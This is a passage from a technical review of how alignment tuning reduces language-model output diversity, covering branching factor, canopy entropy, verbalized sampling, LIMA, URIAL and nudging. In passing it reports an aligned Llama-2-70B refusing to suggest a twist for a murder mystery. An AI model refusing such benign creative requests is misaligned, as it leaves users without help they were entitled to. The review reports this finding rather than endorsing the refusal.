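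RLVR typically gives all correct answers the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps their relative probabilities from before training. A rare correct method becomes more likely as wrong answers disappear, but it stays rare compared with the usual method. *SAGE* (2026) describes this as a systematic neglect of unusual but valid reasoning.

To test the case of equal rewards, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2. A correctly formatted answer earned a reward of 1, whichever number it gave. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up always giving the same answer. In most of them it was 1, which the original model already preferred.

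The formula can't fully explain this result. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a run should collapse onto 1 only if the model already answered 1 almost every time, and it should never collapse onto 2. The training process is a likelier cause. Any split between the two answers earns the same average reward, so only the KL penalty keeps the model near its original ratio, and that penalty is weak when β is low. Chance can make one answer more common in a batch, training then reinforces it more often, and the other answer may become too rare for the model to sample. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising average reward, with the KL penalty only opposing it.

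To remedy this, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of good answers that are unlikely under the reference model, π₀. They choose a threshold for a good answer and use the most likely good answer, z, as an anchor. Every good answer y then gets a reward of r(z) + β ln(π₀(z)/π₀(y)). At the optimum, the added term cancels the probability of y under π₀, so all good answers become equally likely. If the answers with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 are both good and β is 0.5, the second gets a bonus of 0.5 × ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.14. With this change, the model learned to give 1 and 2 about equally often in many runs on the integer task.

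The benefit was less clear on open-ended questions. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward model and compared their method with two standard algorithms. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the semantic diversity of the answers from 0.220 to about 0.19 but increased the variety of wording. Their method, which adjusts the rewards, produced still more varied wording and a better score from a separate reward model, but semantic diversity remained about 0.19, possibly because the method equalises the probabilities of texts, not ideas. If one idea has a hundred good wordings and another has one, the first idea still gets a hundred times the probability. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports a similar limit in creative writing, where emotional arcs and types of opening became less varied even with training methods designed to preserve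 diversity.

### Raters' preference for familiar text

The optimum doesn't change the balance between equally good answers, but people may not judge them as equal. Zhang and colleagues propose that raters favour typical text even when it's no more useful. They draw on psychological findings that people like familiar things and tend to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process.

Their model of the reward is

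r(y) = u(y) + α ln π₀(y) + noise,

where u is the answer's real usefulness. The base model's log-probability stands in for typicality, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ exp(u(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Among equally useful answers, tuning raises each old probability to the power γ and rescales the results, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. If α is twice β, then γ is 3, and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. The effective number of answers falls from 3.60 to 2.43. Creative tasks have many answers of similar quality, so even a slight preference for familiar answers can determine which one the model gives.

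Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful in 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using the largest Llama 3.1 base model to measure typicality, and at 0.65 ± 0.07 using the base version of GLM 4.5. Estimates that far above zero are very unlikely to be due to chance.

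What α measures is less clear. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, relevance or level of detail, and a base model may give a higher probability to the better-written one. Some of the apparent bias could be a reasonable preference for good writing. Comparing ratings of answers matched on clarity and detail as well as correctness would give a better estimate of the bias.

The size of the predicted effect is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from log-probability per token, but their formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is 200 times larger for a 200-token answer. If the reward model learned exactly the relationship they measured, the exponent γ would be 1 + α/(Nβ) for an answer of N tokens. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the original formula gives γ = 6.7, a severe collapse, while the corrected one gives only 1.03 for 200 tokens. At β = 0.001,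 the corrected exponent for the same length is about 3.9. The bias could therefore cause strong narrowing when the penalty is very weak, but the HelpSteer result doesn't show that it generally does.

Power-sharpening can't be the whole explanation, because it never changes the probability ranking of equally good answers, but tuning can change it. In Ansari's random-number test, tuning gemma-3-4b made 17 almost its only answer, although 17 wasn't the base model's most likely answer.

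### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy for mode collapse that requires no training, which they call verbalized sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, rather than for one joke. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, which is a stock joke when the user asks for one joke but a varied set when the user asks for a distribution of jokes.

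When asked to name US states with an ordinary prompt, models kept giving a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, its average distribution over ten trials was close to the states' frequencies in RedPajama, a public collection of training text (KL divergence 0.12). On 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, the method also produced a wider range of correct answers than ordinary prompting, with almost no wrong ones.

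For poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling raised the measured diversity of meaning to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary prompting. In a separate study, 30 annotators per task rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and they also found the outputs from verbalized sampling more diverse.

| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
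|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The list without probabilities is an important control because a model that writes five answers in one reply has the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them, which it can't do across separate requests. For jokes, listing alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement. For poems and stories, most of the improvement appeared only when the prompt also asked for probabilities.

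The method also gives users rough control over variety. They can ask for answers with probabilities below a chosen threshold, and a lower threshold produces more unusual answers. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The basic version somewhat reduced writing quality, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though less in large models. A version that also asked the model to think step by step avoided this loss.

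More varied output was also useful as training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 maths problems, then trained small Qwen models on the problems. Before this training, the Qwen models averaged 32.8% on three maths tests. Problems from ordinary prompting lowered the average to 30.6%, problems written as a plain list raised it to 34.3%, and problems from the best version of verbalized sampling raised it to 37.5%.

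In the Tulu 3 models, verbalized sampling, which asks for several different answers, kept the diversity of poems at about 30% throughout the training stages, while ordinary prompting fell to 10.8% after DPO. At that stage, verbalized sampling retained about two-thirds of the base model's diversity and ordinary prompting about a quarter. Much of the lost variety must therefore still be available in the tuned model with a different prompt. But this isn't evidence that raters' taste for the familiar caused the loss, because verbalized sampling could work just as well if SFT or a low β were responsible.

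### The effect of the chat template

Prompt format also affects how varied the output is. Yun and colleagues compared each model's official chat template with a plain prompt containing only the instruction. They tested five tuned models on nine tasks at a temperature of 1 and p = 0.9. The plain prompt gave more varied output in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one story-completion task, it raised the semantic diversity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.19 to 0.38 and that of an SFT-only Tulu 3 model from 0.39 to 0.56. When Yun and colleagues asked for 1,024 news headlines, those written with the chat template were overwhelmingly about science, while the plain prompt also produced headlines about sport, health and politics.

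One intermediate format kept the template's layout but replaced its markers with meaningless ones, and another used only the plain words "user" and "assistant". Both still gave less variety than the bare instruction, so models seem to respond to anything that looks like a conversation, not just to the exact markers they saw in training. The template also lowered entropy early in the answer, where the gap between base and aligned models is usually widest.

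Some of the extra variety may not be useful. Without a template, a tuned model might treat the instruction as part of a document and produce text unrelated to the task, which would also raise a diversity score. Yun and colleagues found that using a different format from the one used in training hurt performance on maths problems and on instructions with strict requirements, but made little difference to general knowledge questions.

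Yang and colleagues used chat templates only for tuned models, so their measurement of SFT combines the effect of training with the effect of switching to a chat format. The later stages don't have this problem because the model uses a template both before and after DPO or PPO. If a plain prompt raised the RLHFlow SFT model's BF from 2.35 most of the way back to 4.05, SFT would have taught the model to answer narrowly in conversations while leaving most of its variety intact elsewhere.

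## Whether a lower branching factor means less varied content

The branching factor (BF) treats all tokens alike, so it can't distinguish varied wording from varied ideas. If tuning removed only alternative wordings, a model could lose most of its BF and still have as many ideas as its base model. A tuned model could also keep a fairly high BF while making the same point in every answer. This difference matters to someone who asks for ten story plots.

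### Wording and meaning

Suppose we could sort every possible answer to a prompt by its meaning, with each text belonging to exactly one meaning. The entropy of the text would then split into two parts:

H(text) = H(meaning) + H(wording | meaning).

H(meaning) is the uncertainty about what the answer will say, and H(wording | meaning) is the uncertainty about its exact words once the meaning is fixed. The branching factor depends only on the sum of the two, so it could fall because the meaning varies less or because the wording does.

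Suppose two models write 50-token answers. A repetitive model always makes the same point but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at every step. Its entropy is 50 × ln 2, or 34.7 nats, and its BF is 2. A plot-switching model chooses one of four equally likely, unrelated plots with its first token and then writes that plot in fixed words. Its entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and its BF is 1.03. The repetitive model has the higher BF, but a reader would find the plot-switching model far more varied.

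BF limits how varied a model's meanings can be, because the entropy of the meaning can't exceed the entropy of the text. At a BF of 1.2, a model has about 38 effective 20-token answers, so it can express at most the equivalent of 38 equally likely meanings. For long answers, the limit is too high to matter. At 200 tokens, the same BF allows the equivalent of about 7 × 10¹⁵ equally likely meanings.

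Yang and colleagues use two invented single-step distributions to show how BF can differ from variety. In the synonym case, a model chooses between two near-synonyms with equal probability and then continues in almost the same way. BF is 2, yet any two answers are nearly identical. In the rare-branch case, one token has a probability of 99%, and another, which leads to a very different continuation, has 1%. BF is about 1.06, but Yang and colleagues count this as high diversity because the rare answer differs so much from the usual one. They conclude that the two cases rank in opposite orders by BF and by comparisons between sampled answers.

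The synonym case is convincing, but the rare-branch case is much less so. Measures of diversity usually average over pairs of answers, and only about 2% of the rare-branch model's pairs would contain one answer of each kind. If completely different answers are a distance of 1 apart, that model's average distance is about 0.02. In the synonym case, half of all pairs differ, so the average is lower only if the near-synonyms are less than 0.04 apart. There is also a 60% chance that 50 samples from the rare-branch model would not include the rare answer. The plot-switching model is a better example of high variety at a low BF, since all four of its plots are common.

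### Counting repeated phrases

Yang and colleagues also checked whether BF correlates with Distinct-N, a standard measure of variety in wording. Distinct-N is the number of different runs of N consecutive words in a set of answers, divided by the total number of runs. They expected a higher BF to produce a higher score, but the correlation was strongly positive, strongly negative or absent, depending on the model and task.

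One likely reason is that Distinct-N falls as texts get longer. Suppose a model draws each word with equal probability from a list of 100. A 100-word sample will contain about 63 different words, for a Distinct-1 score of 0.63. A 1,000-word sample will contain nearly all 100, for a score of 0.10. The model's BF is 100 in both cases. Some versions of Distinct-N correct for length, but Yang and colleagues note that the corrected score still depends on vocabulary size.

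They argue that BF is the more fundamental measure because it describes a model's whole distribution rather than a few samples. They point out that two models can produce equally diverse samples even if the KL divergence between them is infinite, and claim that BF captures this difference, but in general it doesn't. A model that always writes A or B with equal probability has an infinite KL divergence from one that always writes C or D, but both have a BF of 2.

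The lack of correlation between branching factor and Distinct-N is weak evidence about diversity of meaning, because Distinct-N counts synonyms as different words. Yang and colleagues leave the relationship between branching factor and semantic diversity on individual prompts to later research.

### Adding length back in

BF is an average per token, so it also leaves out how much a model writes. *Preference Alignment Improves Information Conveyance in Language Models* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), 2026) proposes a measure that includes length, Canopy Entropy. The canopy is the set of all complete answers a model could write, pictured as the leaves of a tree.

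To compute Canopy Entropy, researchers add up the entropy at every step of an answer until the model stops, then average the totals over many answers and prompts. The end marker is one of the tokens the model can draw, so the total includes uncertainty about when to stop. Cheng and colleagues prove that the result equals the joint entropy of an answer's length and its text:

CE = H(length) + H(text | length).

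The proof pads answers with end markers, as Yang and colleagues do in their theory, so that each padded sequence corresponds to exactly one combination of length and text. Since a text determines its own length, Canopy Entropy is the H that the BF formula divides by length.

A model with a lower branching factor (BF) can have higher total entropy if its answers are longer. A model with a BF of 3 that writes 50 tokens has a total entropy of 50 × ln 3, or 54.9 nats. A model with a BF of 2 that writes 100 tokens has 100 × ln 2, or 69.3 nats. The second model has fewer options per token, but its effective number of answers is nearly 1.8 million times larger.

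When output lengths vary, the result also depends on how researchers average. Cheng and colleagues imagine a model that writes a two-word essay half the time, with 100 options for each word, and otherwise a ten-word essay with two options for each word. BF gives every essay equal weight, so it is the square root of 100 × 2, or about 14. They also define generation perplexity, which divides the total entropy by the average length and so gives every word equal weight. It is only about 4, because most of the words are in the long essays. Both figures are correct, but "14 options per word" would mislead someone who mostly reads the model's long essays.

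### What happens to the total

Cheng and colleagues compared the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on maths, coding, sentence completion and story writing. They sampled 100 answers to each of 100 prompts per task, at a temperature of 1. The table shows how the branching factor and total entropy changed from the base version to the instruct version.

| Task | Qwen3: BF / total | Llama 3.1: BF / total | Gemma 3: BF / total |
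|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | −6% / −27% | −72% / −76% | −77% / −88% |
| Coding | −42% / −61% | −74% / −61% | −68% / −97% |
| Sentence completion | −63% / −87% | −68% / −81% | −82% / −53% |
| Stories | −48% / +2% | −63% / −64% | −75% / +29% |

BF fell in all 12 comparisons, by 60% to 80% in eight of them. Total entropy fell in ten. Both exceptions were in story writing, where total entropy rose by 29% for Gemma 3 and stayed about the same for Qwen3 (a 2% rise, with a standard error of 3.5 points).

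Gemma 3's total entropy rose because its answers got longer. The published figures imply that its average answer grew from about 330 tokens to 1,120, which more than offset the lower entropy per token. Llama 3.1's average answer shrank from about 660 tokens to 440, so shorter answers and lower entropy per token both reduced its total entropy.

The rise depends on how entropy is calculated, though. When Cheng and colleagues kept the 5,000 most likely tokens at each step instead of 100, Gemma 3's increase shrank to 4.4%, with a standard error of 6.8 points, and Qwen3's total fell by 25%. Base models give more of their probability to unlikely tokens than instruct models do, so the 100-token limit left out more of their entropy. It lowered the total by about a fifth for Gemma 3's base version, but by only 3% for its instruct version.

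Some base models also hardly attempted the task. One prompt asked for a creative solution to the problems of Clara, an overworked student. The base version of Llama 3.1 produced only another question, about how she could decide what to do. The base version of Gemma 3 produced a note about how the answers would be marked. Such replies are short, which lowers the base model's total regardless of how many stories it could write.

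Including five worked examples in the prompt had the opposite effect. Base models often went on to invent more questions and answers, while instruct models copied the short answers in the examples. Total entropy fell after tuning in all 12 comparisons, including drops of 46% to 88% for stories. So whether tuning raises or lowers total entropy for stories depends strongly on the prompt. The drop in BF is much more robust because it appeared in every comparison under all three set-ups.

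### Whether longer answers stay informative

Cheng and colleagues argue that tuning changes both the amount of uncertainty and how it is distributed. For each prompt, they computed the correlation between an answer's length and its average entropy per token. A negative correlation means that longer answers tend to be more predictable per token.

The correlation rose after tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons. The largest change was for Qwen3 on coding, from −0.41 to 0.61. The exception was Llama 3.1 on sentence completion, where it fell from −0.26 to −0.29, well within the margin of error. According to the ICML abstract, aligned models "consistently" show a stronger positive correlation, but for stories the correlation remained slightly negative in two of the three instruct models.

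The correlation may rise from a negative value towards zero only because, as Yang and colleagues found, base models lose most of their options early in an answer, while aligned models start with few. In a base model, the predictable later tokens lower the average for long answers. An aligned model's curve is flatter, which would raise the correlation even if the later part of its answer contained nothing new.

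The clearly positive correlations need another explanation, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that longer answers from tuned models remain informative. But high entropy can also be a sign of confusion. Suppose a model usually solves a maths problem in 100 tokens with 0.1 nats per token, but sometimes goes wrong and writes 300 tokens with 0.5 nats per token. Length and entropy would be perfectly correlated, even though the long answers are the worst ones. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether the long, high-entropy answers are more often correct or contain more distinct points.

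The correlation also depends on the prompt. It rose in nine of 12 comparisons when the prompt included five worked examples. On maths, the correlation for Gemma 3's base version rose from −0.13 without examples to 0.51 with them, a larger change than tuning produced in that model on the same task.

### From entropy to meaning

To test more directly how entropy relates to meaning, Cheng and colleagues used a separate model to convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They measured semantic diversity as the average cosine distance between the embeddings of answers to the same prompt, which is zero if the embeddings all point in the same direction. This gave 2,400 data points, one for each combination of prompt and model.

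Cheng and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts semantic diversity from entropy per token, adjusting for length, task, prompt and model family. It predicts the logit of the distance D, ln(D/(1 − D)), because D lies between 0 and 1. An increase of one standard deviation in entropy raised the logit by 0.69 for base models and by 2.01 for tuned models. They conclude that tuned models convert uncertainty into variety of meaning nearly three times as efficiently as base models.

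In the regression, tuned models also had a starting point 0.325 lower on the logit scale. The table converts the coefficients for sentence completion into distances, leaving out the adjustments for length.

| Entropy per token | Semantic distance, base | Semantic distance, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.45 | 0.69 |

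The average here covers base and tuned models together, and tuned models are mostly below it. Their predicted diversity overtakes that of base models about a quarter of a standard deviation above the average. Judging by the published BFs, this is a BF of roughly 3.3, while the highest average for any tuned model on any task was 3.07. A steeper slope means that variety of meaning grows faster as entropy rises, but it also means that variety disappears faster as entropy falls, and tuning makes entropy fall. (The length adjustments differ between base and tuned models, so the exact crossing point would vary with length.)

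The slopes may differ because base and tuned models have different ranges of entropy. Going from no choices to a few can change an answer's meaning a great deal, while adding options to a model that already has many may mostly add synonyms. Suppose base and tuned models both followed the curve D = R/(R + 1), where R is the entropy per token in nats. On the logit scale, its slope is 1/R. The published BFs imply an average entropy of about 1.53 nats for the base models and 0.48 for the tuned ones. The curve is therefore 3.2 times as steep at the tuned average as at the base average, close to the reported ratio of 2.9, even though both kinds of model follow the same curve.

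A shared curve of this shape can't fully explain the results, because it would put the tuned models' fitted line above the base models' at average entropy, and the regression puts it below. But such a curve could still produce a steeper slope, so the slope alone doesn't establish greater efficiency. Cheng and colleagues allowed a curve for the effect of length but assumed a straight line for entropy. A fairer test would allow a curve for both, or compare base and tuned models only where their entropies overlap.

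The steeper slope appeared in every alternative analysis Cheng and colleagues ran, with ratios from 1.7 to 5.2. The lowest ratio came from a measure that doesn't use embeddings. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, judged whether pairs of the 24 answers to each prompt were semantically similar. The researchers then grouped the similar answers and computed the entropy over the groups to estimate H(meaning). This analysis also compared different models on the same prompt, which may partly explain the lower ratio.

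Grouping answers by similarity can put dissimilar answers together. If the judge considers answer A similar to B and B similar to C, all three end up in one group, even if A and C have little in common. Embeddings compress any text into a list of numbers of the same length, which, as Cheng and colleagues note, can make long answers seem more alike than they are.

The results are good evidence that the same entropy can go with different amounts of semantic variety in base and tuned models, but weaker evidence for the abstract's claim that tuning "fundamentally reorganizes" uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is descriptive rather than causal. The ICML title attributes the effect to preference alignment, but comparing base and instruct models can't separate preference tuning from SFT or the switch to a chat format. Measuring the slope after each training stage,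 with the same prompt format throughout, would show which of them matters.

### Comparing the answers themselves

Other researchers have compared sampled answers directly, without using token probabilities. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) did this systematically for RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Yang and colleagues cite that paper as independent evidence that alignment makes samples more alike, and list three of its measures: distinct word sequences corrected for length, embedding similarity, and Self-BLEU, which scores how many word sequences each answer shares with the others. They also cite *One Fish, Two Fish, but Not the Whole Sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025), which reports that alignment reduces models' conceptual diversity.

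These findings fit Zhang and colleagues' results for Tulu 3, whose poems became much more alike in meaning during tuning. In creative writing, the narrowing therefore affects content as well as wording. However, less variety between answers doesn't always mean that a user gets less content.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) examines how alignment affects the range of views in a model's answers. Under distributional pluralism, different samples express different views. Under Overton pluralism, a single answer covers the range of reasonable views. In one of the paper's evaluations, a model classifies an answer's stance as yes, no, both or other. Suppose a base model says yes half the time and no half the time, and its aligned version always presents both sides. The entropy of the stance falls from 0.69 nats to zero, although someone who reads only one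 answer learns more from the aligned model.

Yang and colleagues summarise the finding as a loss of diversity through aggregation. Aligned models gather information into longer, more standardised answers, and Lake and colleagues argue that this preserves useful behaviour from the base model. Suppose a question has four good answers and a base model gives one of them at random each time. A user would need a little over eight samples, on average, to see all four. If an aligned model lists all four every time, the user needs only one sample, even though there is no variety between samples.

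Aggregation can still lose content. If the base model also gives an unusual fifth answer 2% of the time and the aligned model's standard list leaves it out, taking more samples from the aligned model will not recover it. Aggregation also doesn't help when an answer can contain only one choice, such as a random number or the plot of a story. A model that always presents both sides poorly represents a population in which most people hold one view.

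Researchers could test how much content survives aggregation by collecting the distinct points in a hundred base-model answers and checking how many appear in one aligned answer, then in ten. For this they could use another of Lake and colleagues' prompts, which reduces an answer to a two- or three-sentence summary with enough information for someone to write a similar answer. Comparing these summaries would remove much of the variation in wording and length.

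Cheng and colleagues cite *Does Instruction Tuning Reduce Diversity?* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that tuning can make generated programs more varied in meaning but less varied in wording. This may be because more of the programs work. Suppose only 20 of a base model's 100 programs run, and these do ten different things, while 90 of a tuned model's programs run and do 15 different things. The tuned model offers more usable variety, even if its programs look more alike and its BF is much lower. GX-Chen and colleagues found the opposite on open-ended questions, where wording became more varied and meaning less varied.

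Measured diversity also depends on how researchers prompt the model. The subtitle of *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) distinguishes "default collapse" from a loss of "in-context steerability", the ability to adopt different perspectives when the prompt calls for them. Repeated samples from one plain prompt can reveal only default collapse. A different prompt can partly undo that collapse, as verbalized sampling did for Tulu 3's poems.

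## Steering a base model with a few tokens

A few words may be enough to make a base model's output less varied, much as a new prompt can restore some variety to an aligned model's. Yang and colleagues suspect that alignment tuning works roughly this way, by favouring openings such as "Sure" that lead into predictable text. This is a form of the selection view, and its best evidence comes from experiments that get aligned behaviour out of base models with very little or no training.

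### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known form of the selection view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in *LIMA*. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can imitate forum arguments, encyclopaedia entries and exam answers, and on this hypothesis tuning mainly teaches it to write like a helpful assistant.

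If tuning selects behaviour the base model already has, a small amount of data should be enough. Zhou and colleagues used SFT to train a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, with no preference tuning. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote another 200 themselves. The prompts varied, but the answers were all in a similar style.

Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, increasing the number of examples up to 16-fold didn't improve the answers.

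LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no dialogues, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the training data, the new model failed on one of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach a model to converse, so LIMA probably learned most of what it needed in pre-training.

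This argument works well for conversation but doesn't extend to every skill. Crowd workers who compare two answers may mostly reward a clear, helpful style, which is what tuning should provide under the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that 1,000 task-specific examples improved maths and multi-step question answering much more than 1,000 LIMA-style examples did, which suggests that a small dataset can change more than style.

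LIMA was also less reliable than commercial models. It responded safely to only six of ten malicious prompts, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample could produce a weak answer. Some of the extra narrowing in commercial models may come from further training that removes these weak answers.

Training on even this small dataset made the model worse at prediction. As training went on, LIMA's perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose, while ChatGPT rated LIMA's own answers higher. Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off in RLHF models. The trade-off fits the selection view, since a model that concentrates on one style gives less probability to text in other styles.

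### Which tokens move

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the hypothesis more directly by comparing base and aligned models token by token. They had the aligned model answer a question, always taking its most likely token. For each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the preceding tokens, and checked how high it ranked the aligned model's next token by probability. A position is "unshifted" if the base model ranks that token first, "marginal" if second or third, and "shifted" if lower.

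For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, an average of 77.7% of positions over 1,000 instructions were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal, leaving 7.8% shifted. This is slightly more than the 5–7% that Lin and colleagues give for three pairs of models, including this one. Two of the three aligned models were tuned only with SFT.

The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or belonged to refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Words carrying factual information were mostly unshifted. In an answer about the Chihuahua, for example, the base model's top-ranked tokens included the breed's name and the figures for its weight and length.

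The differences were largest at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's chosen tokens ranked higher than fifth on average in the base model's predictions. The probability the base model gave to these tokens kept rising through the answer and came close to 1 towards the end.

Lin and colleagues take the small share of shifted tokens as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. But two models that have learned English will agree on many tokens given the same preceding text. Comparing two unrelated base models in the same way would give a baseline. If they also agreed at about 78% of positions, the agreement between base and aligned models would be much weaker evidence for the hypothesis.

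Counting tokens also gives "Sure" the same weight as a token that decides whether the answer is right. If a 100-token calculation has a minus sign instead of a plus, 99% of its tokens may be correct, but the result will still be wrong. Similarly, if a base model ranks "yes" first and "no" second where the aligned model outputs "no", that position counts as marginal even though the two models give opposite answers.

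The main problem for studying diversity is that ranks don't measure how sharp a distribution is. Suppose a base model gives one token a probability of 20% and eight others 10% each, and tuning raises the first to 99% and leaves 1% for one other token. The position counts as unshifted because the top token is the same, but the branching factor (BF) falls from 8.7 to 1.06. A model could therefore lose nearly all its variety without any shifted tokens.

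The rising probabilities are therefore better evidence for Yang and colleagues' hypothesis than the share of shifted tokens. If the base model gives the next token a probability close to 1, its BF at that position is also close to 1, so the base model becomes very predictable once it has the aligned model's text as context. Some of this would probably happen anyway, because base models also become more predictable as they generate their own text, and because an aligned model's most likely tokens should be easy to predict. Measuring both models' entropy on the same text would show how much of the gap remains when they share an opening.

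### Three examples instead of tuning

Lin and colleagues also tried to get aligned behaviour from base models without changing the models. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011-token text before every question. The text consists of general instructions for an assistant and three example answers in a typical chatbot style. The examples restate the question in a friendly way, give a numbered list where appropriate and end with a summary.

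They tested it on Just-Eval-Instruct, 1,000 instructions they assembled from existing datasets. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, while ChatGPT scored safety on 200 harmful or provocative requests. The table shows the average scores.

| Base model | Simple prompt | URIAL | Developer's aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
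| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

URIAL beat tuning in two of the three cases. It was also not very sensitive to the choice of examples, since a different set gave Mistral-7B a score of 4.64. It even made Llama-2-7B safer without training, raising its safety score from 1.57 with a simple prompt to 4.29 with three examples and 4.97 with eight.

This is stronger evidence for the selection view than LIMA, because the model itself is unchanged. It also satisfies the stricter version of that view, since a short prompt is enough to bring out the behaviour. However, Lin and colleagues found that open models, with or without URIAL, were still behind OpenAI's on maths and coding, and they expect that tuning may remain necessary for such tasks.

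Some of their examples also suggest that tuning can damage a model. Mistral-7B with URIAL gave the correct answer that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the aligned version's output denied it. The aligned Llama-2-70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. The superficial alignment hypothesis is about where a model's knowledge comes from, so it still allows for tuning to hide or even erase some of that knowledge.

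Lin and colleagues took only the most likely answer to each instruction, so their scores don't measure variety. But URIAL would be a clean way to test BF, because the base model writes every token of the answer. If three examples lowered its BF to about the aligned model's, format alone could account for most of the narrowing.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments hint that it might not, since aligned models kept a lower BF than their base models even with five worked examples in the prompt. But the examples showed how to do a task, often with a short answer, and weren't designed to imitate a chatbot's style.

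### Nudging a base model when it is uncertain

In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) help the base model while it writes instead of giving it examples at the start. The base model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold. A small aligned model then supplies one word, and the base model continues from there. The small model also determines when the answer ends.

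In one example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team, 26 are called back, and the question is how many didn't make it. The base model, Llama-2-70B, immediately gives the wrong answer, 21. With nudging, a smaller aligned model starts the answer with "Sure, I'd" and later adds "So, let's". The base model then works through the problem and gets the correct answer, 17.

The method depends on base models being uncertain where aligned models would write something different. Fei and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-70B on school maths problems, again using text from the aligned model. The base model's most likely token had a probability below 50% at only 11% of positions, but these included more than 80% of the shifted ones. When that probability was below 10%, the two models' most likely tokens differed more than 90% of the time. Some disagreement is expected there because the base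 model gives no token a high probability.

A small aligned model can often stand in for a large one, but this depends on the model family. At the shifted positions on the same maths problems, the large Llama 2 chat model's top-ranked token was among the small one's top three 83% of the time. For OLMo, an earlier family from the Allen Institute, the figure was below 50% on all three tasks that Fei and colleagues tried.

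The table shows average scores on 11 tests of maths, reasoning and knowledge.

| Large base model and small aligned model | Base alone | Small aligned alone | Nudged | Large aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B and 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2, 27B and 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The best evidence for the selection view comes from a task in which the model joins the last letters of several words. The Gemma 2 base model solved 6.7% of these problems and the small aligned model solved 4.7%, but together they solved 86%, slightly more than the large aligned model's 82%. The small model could hardly have supplied this ability, so the base model must have had most of it already.

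In another task, people either flip or don't flip a coin, and the model has to work out which side is up. Large aligned models tended to answer that the chance was 50%, a mistake that nudging avoided. The large aligned Gemma model got 11% right, compared with 43% for the nudged one.

Other results are less favourable. On a standard set of maths problems, the nudged Gemma model scored 75%, about halfway between the small aligned model (64%) and the large one (85%). It also closed only about half of the gap on MMLU. Tuning may have taught the large model something that a few words can't bring out, or the small model may have chosen poor words at important steps. Nudging the base model with its own large aligned version would help separate these explanations. If that closed the gap, the small model's choices would be the likely cause.

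### Does nudging lower the branching factor?

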